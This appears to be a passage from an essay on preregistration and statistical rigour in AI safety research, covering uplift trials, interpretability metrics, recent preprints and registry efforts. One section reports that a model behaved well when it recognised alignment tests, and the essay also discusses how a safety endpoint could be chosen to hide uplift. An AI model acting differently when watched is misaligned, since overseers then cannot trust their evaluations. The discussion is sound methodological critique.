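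They made two notable changes while still blinded. They replaced the registered significance test with Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts, because too few participants had succeeded for the original test to be suitable. They also cut the pass mark for one of the core tasks to a fifth of its original value, matching what their own staff could achieve, because the materials supplied to participants made the original mark unrealistic. Both deviations are disclosed and seem reasonable. The second affects the primary endpoint, so it would help readers to see results under both pass marks.

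After unblinding, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They label this analysis post hoc in the abstract.

| | Primary endpoint | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do more people complete all three core tasks? | How much does success on a typical task change? |
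| When chosen | Before the trial | After unblinding |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The shared upper limit of 2.62 is a coincidence. The two ratios point in opposite directions partly because they measure different things, but the later model's estimate also differs from the observed result for the core sequence itself. The observed ratio there was 0.79, while the model estimated 1.32 because it also uses data from tasks on which the group with language models did better. Pooling data across tasks is sensible with only nine successes, and the other models the researchers tried gave similar pooled estimates. However, the estimate then depends on how similar the tasks are assumed to be, and nobody had settled that before seeing the results.

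The primary result should take priority as the answer to the registered question, but it should not be treated as evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. What the trial excludes also depends on whether the effect is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The result rules out the planned increase of 21.6 percentage points, since a rough interval for the difference runs from −10 to +7 points, but it does not rule out the planned ratio of 2.1, which is below the interval's upper limit of 2.62 for the ratio.

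The figure of 1.42 is best read as a hypothesis for the next trial. Its interval includes no effect and some harm, though the probability of a benefit under the model is about 85 per cent. The most striking secondary result calls for the same caution. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of those with language models passed the cell-culture task, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others (p = 0.025). In the registered main analysis, which included all participants, the figures were 68.8 and 55.3 per cent (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues examined four such tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so their statement in the discussion that access "did improve" performance on the cell-culture task is too strong.

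In most alignment experiments the researchers hope for a positive result, as an unlearning team does, but a company that wants to release a model would prefer a trial that finds no uplift. It could get that result by choosing an endpoint that almost nobody reaches. There is no sign that this happened here, since independent forecasters also expected much higher success rates (12 and 27 per cent). But a trial with very few successes is weak evidence of no uplift whatever the reason for them, so its plan needs a minimum success rate below which the test is void.

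In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) reverse some of the usual statistical advice because they regard a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. They recommend lenient corrections for multiple tests and a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want researchers to support a claim of safety with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. They measure uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect to plan for.

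By that example, the biology trial was large enough. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without language models, a fivefold increase would mean 33 per cent succeed with them, and a trial of this size would detect that more than 95 per cent of the time. The primary result's upper limit of 2.62 is also well below five. But Hong and colleagues had not registered fivefold as their limit, and adopting it now would mean choosing a threshold after knowing that the result meets it. A smaller increase might also be dangerous.

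Like PGR, the uplift ratio is unreliable when its denominator is small. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without AI, as a warning that deserves the highest scrutiny. But if language models made no difference and only one person in the biology trial had succeeded, there would have been about a 50% chance that this person was in the language-model group, which would have set off the warning. A registered plan could require a minimum number of successes before the ratio counts. It could also use the pooled model as the primary analysis of the next trial, which would make the 1.42 a prediction that new data could contradict.

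## When the right measure is not yet known

Hong and colleagues could measure success by whether volunteers completed a laboratory task. Researchers who want to know what a model represents, or whether it is deceiving them, often have no such clear measure, so fixing a metric in advance could commit them to the wrong one.

### The case against committing early

In a young field, finding the right measure can be most of the discovery. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. If Anthropic had registered a threshold of, say, 2 per cent, it could have announced a success. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers doubted the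 perfect score and found a more useful measure by subtracting a direction from the model's activations to weaken this recognition. The rate then rose to about 8 per cent.

Locking a plan too soon can also commit a team to months of work on a poor proxy. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders at a given sparsity. Nobody could say what a smaller but nonzero error meant for the tool's usefulness. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of approach, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year. A team could have preregistered a reconstruction target, met it and learned just as little.

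Surpr
ises are even harder to plan for. One commenter on the team's post argues that nobody can describe the benefits of the most important breakthroughs in advance. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of the post, similarly argues that understanding a network may have benefits that no metric chosen beforehand would capture. Writing a plan and recording every departure from it also takes time, and researchers who change their minds daily would spend much of the week on records.

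These are good reasons to leave some work unregistered, but the examples don't all count against registration. The Google DeepMind team settled on reconstruction error without registering anything. They might have noticed the problem sooner if they had been required to write down what a given score would let them conclude. The examples of Newton and Darwin also leave out the many curious people who followed a hunch and found nothing.

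### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues apply the argument to autoencoders in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Autoencoders lost to simpler methods in tests where the researcher names a concept and the tool has to detect it or steer the model towards it. They did well in tasks where the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, a researcher might ask which concepts predict clicks on news headlines and learn from the autoencoder's features that "surprise" is one of them. A linear probe can't discover these concepts because the researcher has to specify a concept before training it.

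Peng and colleagues attribute the losses on known concepts partly to the information that an autoencoder discards. Smith and colleagues had expected the autoencoder's features to generalise better despite the missing information. Nanda reports that his team has seen the same split between known and unknown concepts, but his team's negative results are among those that Peng and colleagues set out to explain.

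The distinction is plausible, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing which tasks had succeeded. They discuss only two positive results in detail and acknowledge that some newer studies have found autoencoders useful for known concepts too. The distinction is therefore a hypothesis to test on new tasks.

Researchers can also register a success criterion before they know which concepts a method will find. For example, they could have an autoencoder and a comparison method, such as asking a language model for suggestions, each propose 20 concepts from half of a set of headlines. They could then count how many of each method's concepts predict clicks on the other half. Before starting, they could register the scoring rule, the comparison method and the margin that would count as success.

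### Four registrations that fitted badly

Four studies from 2026 show how registered criteria can go wrong or leave a result hard to interpret. All four are single-author preprints with no sign of journal or conference review.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model's activations contain information about an option it is about to reject. Gemma 4 31B chose between two branches of a small graph described in text. A probe then read the activations from just before the answer and tried to identify one state on the rejected branch from six candidates. A matched pair of graphs counted as correct only if the probe was right about both. On 293 pairs reserved for a single final test, the probe scored 2.0 per cent, slightly below the 2.8 per cent expected from independent guesses. A baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5 per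 cent. The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, and it clearly beat only one.

The result could equally have meant that the information was not there in a readable form or that the probe could not read it. Later checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even some labels printed in the prompt. The plan had required evidence that the model could do the task, but had not required the probe to pass an easy test first.

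A better probe then exposed a flaw in the task. Each graph had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch, so anything that could identify the chosen state could find the other by elimination. On the development data, this shortcut scored 81.8 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for the better probe.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied how a model's confidence changes when a user disputes its answer. Tran predicted that, after misleading pressure, a probe of the model's internal state would be a better indicator of whether the answer was correct than the model's stated confidence. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. Tran also predicted that pressure would raise stated confidence but not the probe's estimate. Instead, stated confidence fell by 0.17.

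Both hypotheses failed, and Tran labels everything else in the paper, except two later registered studies, exploratory. The most interesting pattern is in the exploratory part. Models change their answers when the user supplies a specific answer and rarely correct themselves otherwise. On 200 questions, asking Qwen2.5-7B to answer again corrected none of its errors, whereas telling it the right answer corrected 65. The registration worked as intended by keeping Tran from presenting this pattern as the original prediction.

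A registered metric can also reward the wrong thing. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed and tried to predict when each would suddenly learn to copy repeated sequences. Howe's forecast relied on an internal component that forms earlier in training, while the rival method used the training loss. The registered metric was rank correlation, which measures how well a method orders the runs from earliest to latest.

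| Method | Rank correlation | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
| Internal component | 0.977 | 975 training steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 training steps |

The new method had no advantage on the registered metric. But a method can rank the runs perfectly by detecting the change as it happens, without forecasting anything. Howe reports the registered comparison as a failure and calls the metric "wrong as designed". Warning time alone would have been no better as a metric, because an alarm that sounds at the start of every run gives the longest warning.

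Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, tested whether two versions of GPT write more similar programs from a psychological theory when the theory is written as labelled instructions instead of prose. One hypothesis was about changing a single input to the programs, and the other was about changing two inputs together. Each had to pass all 27 criteria on both a raw scale and a rank-based scale, but only 19 of the 108 checks passed.

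Requiring all 108 checks to pass makes a false success very unlikely, but it can also miss a real effect. If a real effect had a 95 per cent chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, it would pass all 108 only about once in 250 trials. Overlap between the checks would improve those odds. In this trial, a more lenient rule would probably have changed little, because 89 checks failed and one of the two main measures stayed near chance throughout.

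The other main measure, the reduction in distance between the programs, was harder to interpret. For the second hypothesis it was 0.517 on the raw scale and 0.069 on the rank scale, but the plan required at least 0.15 on both. Panossian realised only after seeing the results that converting to ranks may compress the measure, which would make the same minimum stricter on that scale. The plan also had no positive control (a case with a known effect), so nobody can say how small an effect the trial could have detected.

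Panossian's trial also shows how burdensome an elaborate plan can be. Sending all 320 requests to the models took about eight minutes, but Panossian abandoned three attempts to seal the plan before one succeeded. One of the 13 validity rules required every run to finish on its first attempt. Three runs timed out while checking stored timestamp files, before reading any data from the experiment, and Panossian repeated them. A strict reading of the rule would invalidate the second hypothesis's results. Panossian discloses this and argues that the results stand because the timeouts had nothing to do with the data.

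### Ways to explore and still run a test

The simplest reply to the case against registration is that researchers can explore freely if they label the results exploratory. Labelling takes almost no time, and Tran's paper shows that it can be done thoroughly. But a label doesn't reveal how many analyses the researcher tried, and readers who see only the headline may never see the label. Labelling therefore limits what a careful reader will believe, but it doesn't make the finding more reliable.

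Splitting the data gives stronger protection. Sion generated 300 groups of graphs for development and another 300 for one final test. By the end of development the probe scored 3.0 per cent against 15.6 for the text baseline, so the final result was no surprise. Running the test anyway used up data that could have tested a better probe. This mattered little for Sion, who could generate new graphs and spent about $4 on computing for the whole project. It would matter far more to a team with only three suitable models or 150 volunteers. A split also can't reveal a fault that both parts share, such as the shortcut by elimination.

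Staged plans with decision rules can prevent some of this waste, and Vaccaro's template already allows for them. Sion used one such rule to stop work on a smaller model, which chose the right branch in only 9 of 16 cases, below the required 70 per cent. For a redesigned version of the experiment, Sion required the probe to identify an easy label at least 80 per cent of the time. The probe was right only 39.9 per cent of the time, so Sion classed the main result as inconclusive instead of negative.

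With more data and a different layer of the model, the probe scored 88.6 per cent on the easy label, then 52.1 per cent on the rejected branch, where guessing gives 50. Sion still treats this result as exploratory, but it is much more informative than the original failure because the probe had already worked on the easy label. Staged plans cover only the problems somebody foresaw. Sion's original plan included a test of the model's competence but overlooked the need to test the probe's.

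Simulated data can reveal some problems that nobody foresaw. In the redesigned experiment, the two graphs in each pair had opposite correct answers. An uninformed probe that always gives opposite answers gets both right half the time, not 25 per cent of the time as Sion had first assumed. In simulations of such a probe, the results met the original rule for success every time. Sion replaced the rule before recording any activations for this experiment.

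Researchers can also explore freely and register only the follow-up. After the first two hypotheses failed, Tran registered two tests of a narrower claim about errors that models still make when the question is repeated once. The claim was that models rarely correct these errors unless someone supplies an answer, and it would fail for any model that corrected at least 15 per cent of them without one. None of the four models reached 15 per cent under the scoring method that Tran had registered as taking priority. Under another method, one model corrected 24 of 160 errors, exactly 15 per cent, which would have counted as a failure. Tran published both results, so readers can see how narrowly the claim passed.

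A follow-up test provides little evidence if it is very unlikely to fail. Howe first predicted that copying would appear about 975 steps after the alarm, but halving the learning rate more than doubled that delay. Across 80 runs, Howe then found that the alarm usually sounded about 84 per cent of the way to the appearance of copying. Howe registered a predicted range based on this pattern and tested it on five runs at a new learning rate. All five fell within the range, but it was wide enough to include all 80 earlier runs. Even a range that contained only 80 per cent of runs would contain all five about a third of the time.

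Follow-up tests are not always run. Sion decided against a final test of the redesigned experiment because, with about 600 new groups of graphs, it would have had only a 35 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the development data. The decision was sensible, but it means that one pattern, in which chosen routes seemed easier to read than rejected ones, remains untested.

### Exploring against the clock

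Nanda's team has adopted a practice between free exploration and a fixed test. Its researchers choose a long-term goal, which they call a North Star, and then look for a proxy task that they can measure today and that tracks progress towards the goal. For example, the goal could be to make a future model stop believing that it is in a test, and the proxy task could be to do the same to a current model. The team considers a proxy task good if succeeding at it would change the researchers' minds about their progress towards the goal. Reconstruction error fails that criterion because nobody knew what to conclude when it improved.

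Some projects start with a proxy task, while others start with curiosity in a setting the researchers expect to be fruitful, such as transcripts from a model's training. Nanda's team aims to stop after two weeks and look for an objective task that shows whether the discovery is true and useful. If the discovery fails, the researchers try another approach or another problem. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first and designing new ones only when those fail.

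The time limit works as a kill criterion even when nobody knows the right measure, so it suits exploration. But it is easy to evade if a team can restart it whenever it tries another approach to the same problem, so the team should also limit the number of restarts. Because the researchers choose the validating task after making the discovery, they should write down the task, the baseline and the threshold before running it, which would take minutes.

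*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, warns that optimising for a proxy task makes the proxy more likely to drift away from the goal, an example of Goodhart's law. Critics also object that understanding may pay off unpredictably. This is harder to answer, because two weeks would be far too short for some important work. The team concedes that more ambitious goals might succeed with time and investment. A field can accommodate both approaches if some researchers work without a deadline and don't claim a success before anyone has tested it.

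### A rule for when to register

Whether to register depends on how settled the measure is, how costly a false success would be, and whether other people will act on the result. A rough calculation shows how these combine. Registration is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × *p* × *r* × *H* > *c* + *q* × *t*.

Here *q* is the chance that the measure turns out to be poor, *p* is the chance that the method doesn't work, and *r* is how much registration reduces the chance of a false success when the method doesn't work. *H* is the cost of a false success, *c* is the cost of the plan, and *t* is the cost of repeating the test with a better measure. The formula assumes that registering a poor measure gives no protection.

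Suppose that nine methods in ten don't work and that registration cuts the chance of a false success from 40 to 5 per cent, as in the earlier example of ten independent metrics. Suppose also that the plan takes three days of work and repeating a test takes ten. If the measure is certainly sound, registration is worthwhile when a false success would waste more than about 10 days. If there is an even chance that the measure is poor, that threshold rises to about 51 days. A mistake that the team would correct within a week falls below both thresholds, while one that sends five other researchers in the wrong direction for a month wastes about 100 working days and exceeds both. These inputs are invented, but they show why the same plan can be a waste of time for a pilot and well worth doing for a published claim.

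A measure is ready to register if it can distinguish a known success from a known failure, and if the researchers can say what a bad score would mean. Sion's probe would have failed this check on the printed labels, and so would Howe's metric, which gave a perfect score to a method that offered almost no warning. Panossian could have simulated an effect of known size and compared the two scales before setting one minimum for both. Tran's measures might well have passed. If so, the hypotheses were wrong, and registering them was the right decision.

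| | Only the team will act on the result | Others will act on the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure settled** | Keep a dated private note of the metric and threshold | Register publicly before running the test |
| **Measure unsettled** | Explore with a time limit | Explore on development data, label the findings, and register a follow-up before claiming success |

Public registration is justified when a false success would do serious harm, even if only the team will act on the result. The unlearning team that plans to release its model's weights belongs in the top right cell, because nobody can recall the weights if the claim is wrong. An interpretability team browsing an autoencoder's features for ideas belongs in the bottom left.

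In the hardest cases, a company may have to decide whether to release a model just after discovering that its main safety test no longer works, as nearly happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company can reasonably delay the release on exploratory evidence, since an unnecessary delay usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous model. To claim that the model is safe, the company needs to repair the measure and run a new test, with the threshold fixed before anyone sees the score.

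## Attempts to register experiments in machine learning and AI safety

Machine-learning researchers have tried registered reports on a small scale, at workshops. Safety researchers have mostly discussed the idea.

### Two workshops at NeurIPS

In 2019, a workshop at the computer-vision conference ICCV ran a small trial of reviewing papers before their results existed. A larger pilot followed in December 2020 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its organisers, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, complained in *The pre-registration experiment* (2020) that researchers are rewarded for beating the best score on a benchmark, so failures go unpublished and other groups waste time repeating them. They asked for papers describing experiments that had not yet been run, so that reviewers would have to judge the argument and the design.

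According to the 2021 workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, researchers submitted a proposal of up to five pages by 19 September, and the organisers announced their decisions on 22 October. Authors then had until 7 May 2022 to run the experiments and submit a full paper. This format was a registered report, although the organisers called it preregistration. Reviewers at the second stage checked whether authors had made a "good-faith attempt" to complete the planned experiments. This standard is looser than requiring authors to follow the plan, since an author could complete every experiment and still change the metric.

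The proceedings of the 2020 workshop, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 finished papers but omit proposals that never reached results. Of the eight proposals presented as talks at the workshop, seven became papers in the proceedings. The exception was *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (2020), whose presenter had announced that results were forthcoming. The completion rate for all proposals may have been lower, because the organisers probably chose the more promising ones for talks.

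The share of negative results would be more informative about the format. The organisers summarised this share at the start of the 2021 workshop, but the abstract of that talk, NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), contains no figures. Even with a figure, the format's effect would be hard to judge, because nobody assembled a comparison group of ordinary papers on similar questions.

*The pre-registration workshop* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues) called the 2020 pilot successful and took requests to repeat it as a sign of strong interest, but participation suggests that interest was weaker. The organisers must have accepted at least 24 proposals in 2020, since 23 became papers and one didn't, but they accepted only ten in 2021. One of those ten became *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence, 2022). The 2020 authors discussed their experience in a 15-minute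 panel, but the programme doesn't record what they concluded.

The workshop doesn't seem to have continued after 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, mention only the two NeurIPS editions and describe them as small initiatives with few submissions. An earlier effort, a journal's 2011 special issue on unexpected results, had no successor, according to *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024). Both efforts depended on volunteers, and a researcher who needed a paper at the main conference had little reason to take part.

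### Why registered reports have not taken hold

Gundersen surveyed the submission rules of the 20 top-ranked AI journals and found that 18 encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports. At the time, more than 250 journals across all fields accepted them. He also searched *Royal Society Open Science*, which publishes registered reports, and found none about AI.

He gives several reasons why registered reports fit AI badly. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, most of which have one deadline a year and one round of review. A registered report needs two rounds of review, with enough time between them to run the experiment. A conference with several review cycles could manage this, but it would have to decide what to do with an accepted plan whose authors missed the last deadline. Researchers also compete to publish an idea first, so waiting for a review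 before starting carries a risk that it doesn't in slower fields.

Gundersen rejects the other excuses he considers. He and a colleague had found that 81 per cent of papers at top AI conferences were experimental, which contradicts the excuse that AI research is mostly theoretical. He disputes the claim that AI research is already rigorous by citing failed attempts to reproduce recommender systems and evidence that many results in reinforcement learning can't be trusted. He concludes that there is no good case against registered reports in AI, though he thinks they belong in journals.

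His practical objections are stronger than that conclusion suggests. The NeurIPS workshops solved the deadline problem by accepting proposals in autumn and results the following spring, but the first and last deadlines were more than seven months apart, and a language model can be out of date by then. Reviewing an alignment experiment that takes an afternoon would take far longer than running it. A registered report makes more sense for a trial with human participants, which takes months to prepare anyway.

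### A form for predictive models

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) introduces a lighter procedure that needs no reviewers. It applies to models that predict an outcome from data, which in alignment research would include a linear probe trained to detect harmful prompts.

They illustrate the problem with an earlier study of how widely posts spread on social media. If researchers ask whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, a model can be right almost 100 per cent of the time. If they ask how many re-posts each post will get, the model explains only about 35 per cent of the variation. The first figure is high because few posts reach ten re-posts, so a model that always answered "no" would also do very well. A researcher could try both versions during development and publish only the one that makes the model look better.

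The form therefore has two parts, and researchers complete them at different times.

| Before training any model | Before opening the test data |
|---|---|
| The research question | The final model and how it was trained |
| The outcome and the inputs used to predict it | Any earlier access to the test data |
| How the training and test data are built, filtered and transformed | Secondary analyses |
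| The metric and the baselines | Changes to the first part |

Researchers may look at the data before completing the first part, for example to find missing values, but they may not examine how the inputs relate to the outcome. They don't have to choose a type of model until the second part, because they can compare models on validation data without biasing the final test.

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the preregistration form in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in American teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible inputs. One wanted to register two versions of the problem. Several had to be reminded to commit to particular variables or to a way of handling missing data. One registered a plan to fill gaps with the average value, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the plan.

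At the end, the students said what they would do if accuracy on the test data was disappointing. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three said they would adjust the model and use the test data again, which would make the reported accuracy too high unless they disclosed the reuse. Five of the six students, including two of the three who would reuse the test data, saw benefits in the preregistration form. All six saw obstacles, including the time it takes and the difficulty of knowing the best metric in advance.

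Six students from one department can't show how common these habits are, and no comparison group worked without the form. The sessions also made the form look more effective than it would be in ordinary use, because two of the researchers were there to point out vague answers. A student working alone could have submitted those answers and kept the freedom the form was meant to remove. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023), a blog post about the work by one of the researchers, describes the team as only "cautiously optimistic".

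### A registry for safety experiments

While in a training programme for safety researchers, Aaron Scher wrote *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, which considers a registry for AI safety experiments. Researchers would submit their plans in advance, and a linked journal would guarantee to publish the results whatever they were. Scher hoped this would stop people from unknowingly repeating failed ideas. He also thought automated researchers might one day read thousands of small negative results that no person would have time to combine.

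Scher nevertheless judged the registry a poor idea because of its drawbacks and low chance of success. A failed experiment is weak evidence about a method unless the researchers were competent, so somebody would have to review the work, and the best reviewers probably have better uses for their time. Some safety research is private and would never appear in the registry. Researchers who had registered a dangerous experiment shouldn't have to publish it, but withholding it might reveal something. The registry would also need support from many researchers, who gain little from writing up failures for a venue their colleagues don't respect.

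He doubted one of his own objections, which was that if the registry left out hazardous topics, the gaps might show a novice where to look. He suspected that this argument proved too much, since it would also count against any clear map of the field.

Most of these burdens come from the journal rather than from registration. An unlearning team can already timestamp its plan in an existing registry, keep it private for a time, and skip review. That would do little about unpublished failures, which were Scher's main concern, but it would make metric drift easier to detect. To get more failures published, he suggested less demanding measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

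*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a very small-scale attempt at something like his idea. The project committed its plans to a public repository as plain text files before each pilot run. An automatic check used one registered metric to decide whether an idea could proceed. Every outcome, including failures, went into a catalogue that allowed additions but no deletions, so an AI agent proposing an experiment could find out if that experiment had already failed. But the catalogue contained only the project's own attempts and the published work that an agent had entered. Another 2026 paper had already reported part of one of the project's results, and the catalogue check missed it because nobody had added the paper. A registry for a whole field would have the same weakness if few people contributed.

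### The planned alignment journal

Researchers are also setting up a peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment, with advisers from the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. They plan to pay and name reviewers, publish a reviewer's guide with each accepted paper, and use language models for tasks such as flagging checkable errors. They hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission.

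The journal has not announced that it will accept registered reports. When a reader asked about accepting papers based on their experimental design, one of the founders replied that the editorial board would decide, but it was probably a low priority. The journal will begin with theoretical and conceptual work, which the founder expected to suffer less from publication bias than experimental psychology does. It does not yet plan to publish replications either.

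This is reasonable for a journal that mainly publishes theory. But the founders also want experiments that inform theory, including in scalable oversight and interpretability, where researchers can choose among many measures of success. Paid reviewers would make registered reports more practical here than at a volunteer workshop, so the board could try the format on a few oversight experiments without changing the rest of the journal.

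### A public target without a registry

Researchers can commit to a goal publicly without formally registering it. In 2021 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, announced a project to stop a language model from continuing stories with text that described someone being injured. A second model, the classifier, would block such text. The team would repeatedly search for examples that fooled the classifier and train it on them. They wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury and still wrote stories about as good as before.

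The first report, in May 2022, emphasised that the training had made the classifier harder to fool. The time that people hired to find failures needed per example rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Four months later, the team added a note saying the report's tone had been too positive for such weak results. A follow-up explained that the project had fallen well short of its aim. Failures still turned up in random samples, and the extra training had not made them rarer.

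The original aim worked as an informal registration. Doubling the time needed to find a failure is a real improvement, but anyone who remembered the aim could see that it was a different kind of success. The aim was public and the team didn't hide the remaining failures, so this wasn't clearly metric drift. The change was mainly in emphasis, and the team corrected it.

A formal plan might have prevented the problem by replacing "never" with a maximum failure rate. If a system produces no failures in *n* random samples, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. To show that failures occur less than once in 100,000 continuations, a team would need about 300,000 samples without a failure. The plan could also have specified how long the team had to search for adversarial examples and what it would conclude if it found any. According to the follow-up,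 the project had not established a negative result either, since better training choices might have worked. A plan could not have settled whether they would, but it could have specified how many training methods the team would try before giving up.

### Who would compare plans with papers

Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require preregistration for behavioural experiments on AI agents. At a minimum, authors would say whether they had preregistered and, if not, why. Reviewers would ask how many configurations were tested and expect fuller robustness checks from authors without a preregistered plan. She also suggests separate tracks for preregistered studies. Funding agencies could pay for training and make registration a condition of a grant, as some already do for clinical trials.

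*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) suggests that reviewers in natural language processing could reject a paper for lacking a registered plan only if it tests a hypothesis and concerns an application where mistakes are hard to tolerate. This narrower rule seems the better starting point for alignment, because it would cover claims that a model is safe to release while exempting most early interpretability research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams favour a broader mandate but acknowledge that publishers and reviewers would have to agree to it.

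As with the medical journals, these rules would achieve little unless somebody compared the finished paper with the plan. Hofman and colleagues say that readers and reviewers must do this.

Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial against its registration. At that rate, a conference with 1,000 preregistered papers would need 1,000 to 7,000 hours, which volunteer reviewers are unlikely to provide. Authors could do much of the work faster, since they know what they changed. The conference could require a table that lists every registered measure, where its result appears, and any deviation. But when *Psychological Science* relied on authors to disclose deviations, most of them left some out.

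A conference could therefore pay someone to check a random tenth of the tables against the plans, which would take 100 to 700 hours. An author who hid a change would have only a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be serious, such as withdrawal of the paper. The conference should check all of the few papers that support a decision to release a model. Language models could do the initial comparison and pass possible mismatches to a person, but someone would first need to measure how many mismatches the models miss.

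Funders can see the plan before the work begins, and they can withhold the final payment until they receive a result for every registered measure. This would also reveal studies that never became papers, which a conference can't see. But much alignment research takes place inside AI companies that need no grants and can keep their results private. Checking a company's claim that its model is safe would require an outsider with access to the original plan and the full list of runs, because the company controls both.
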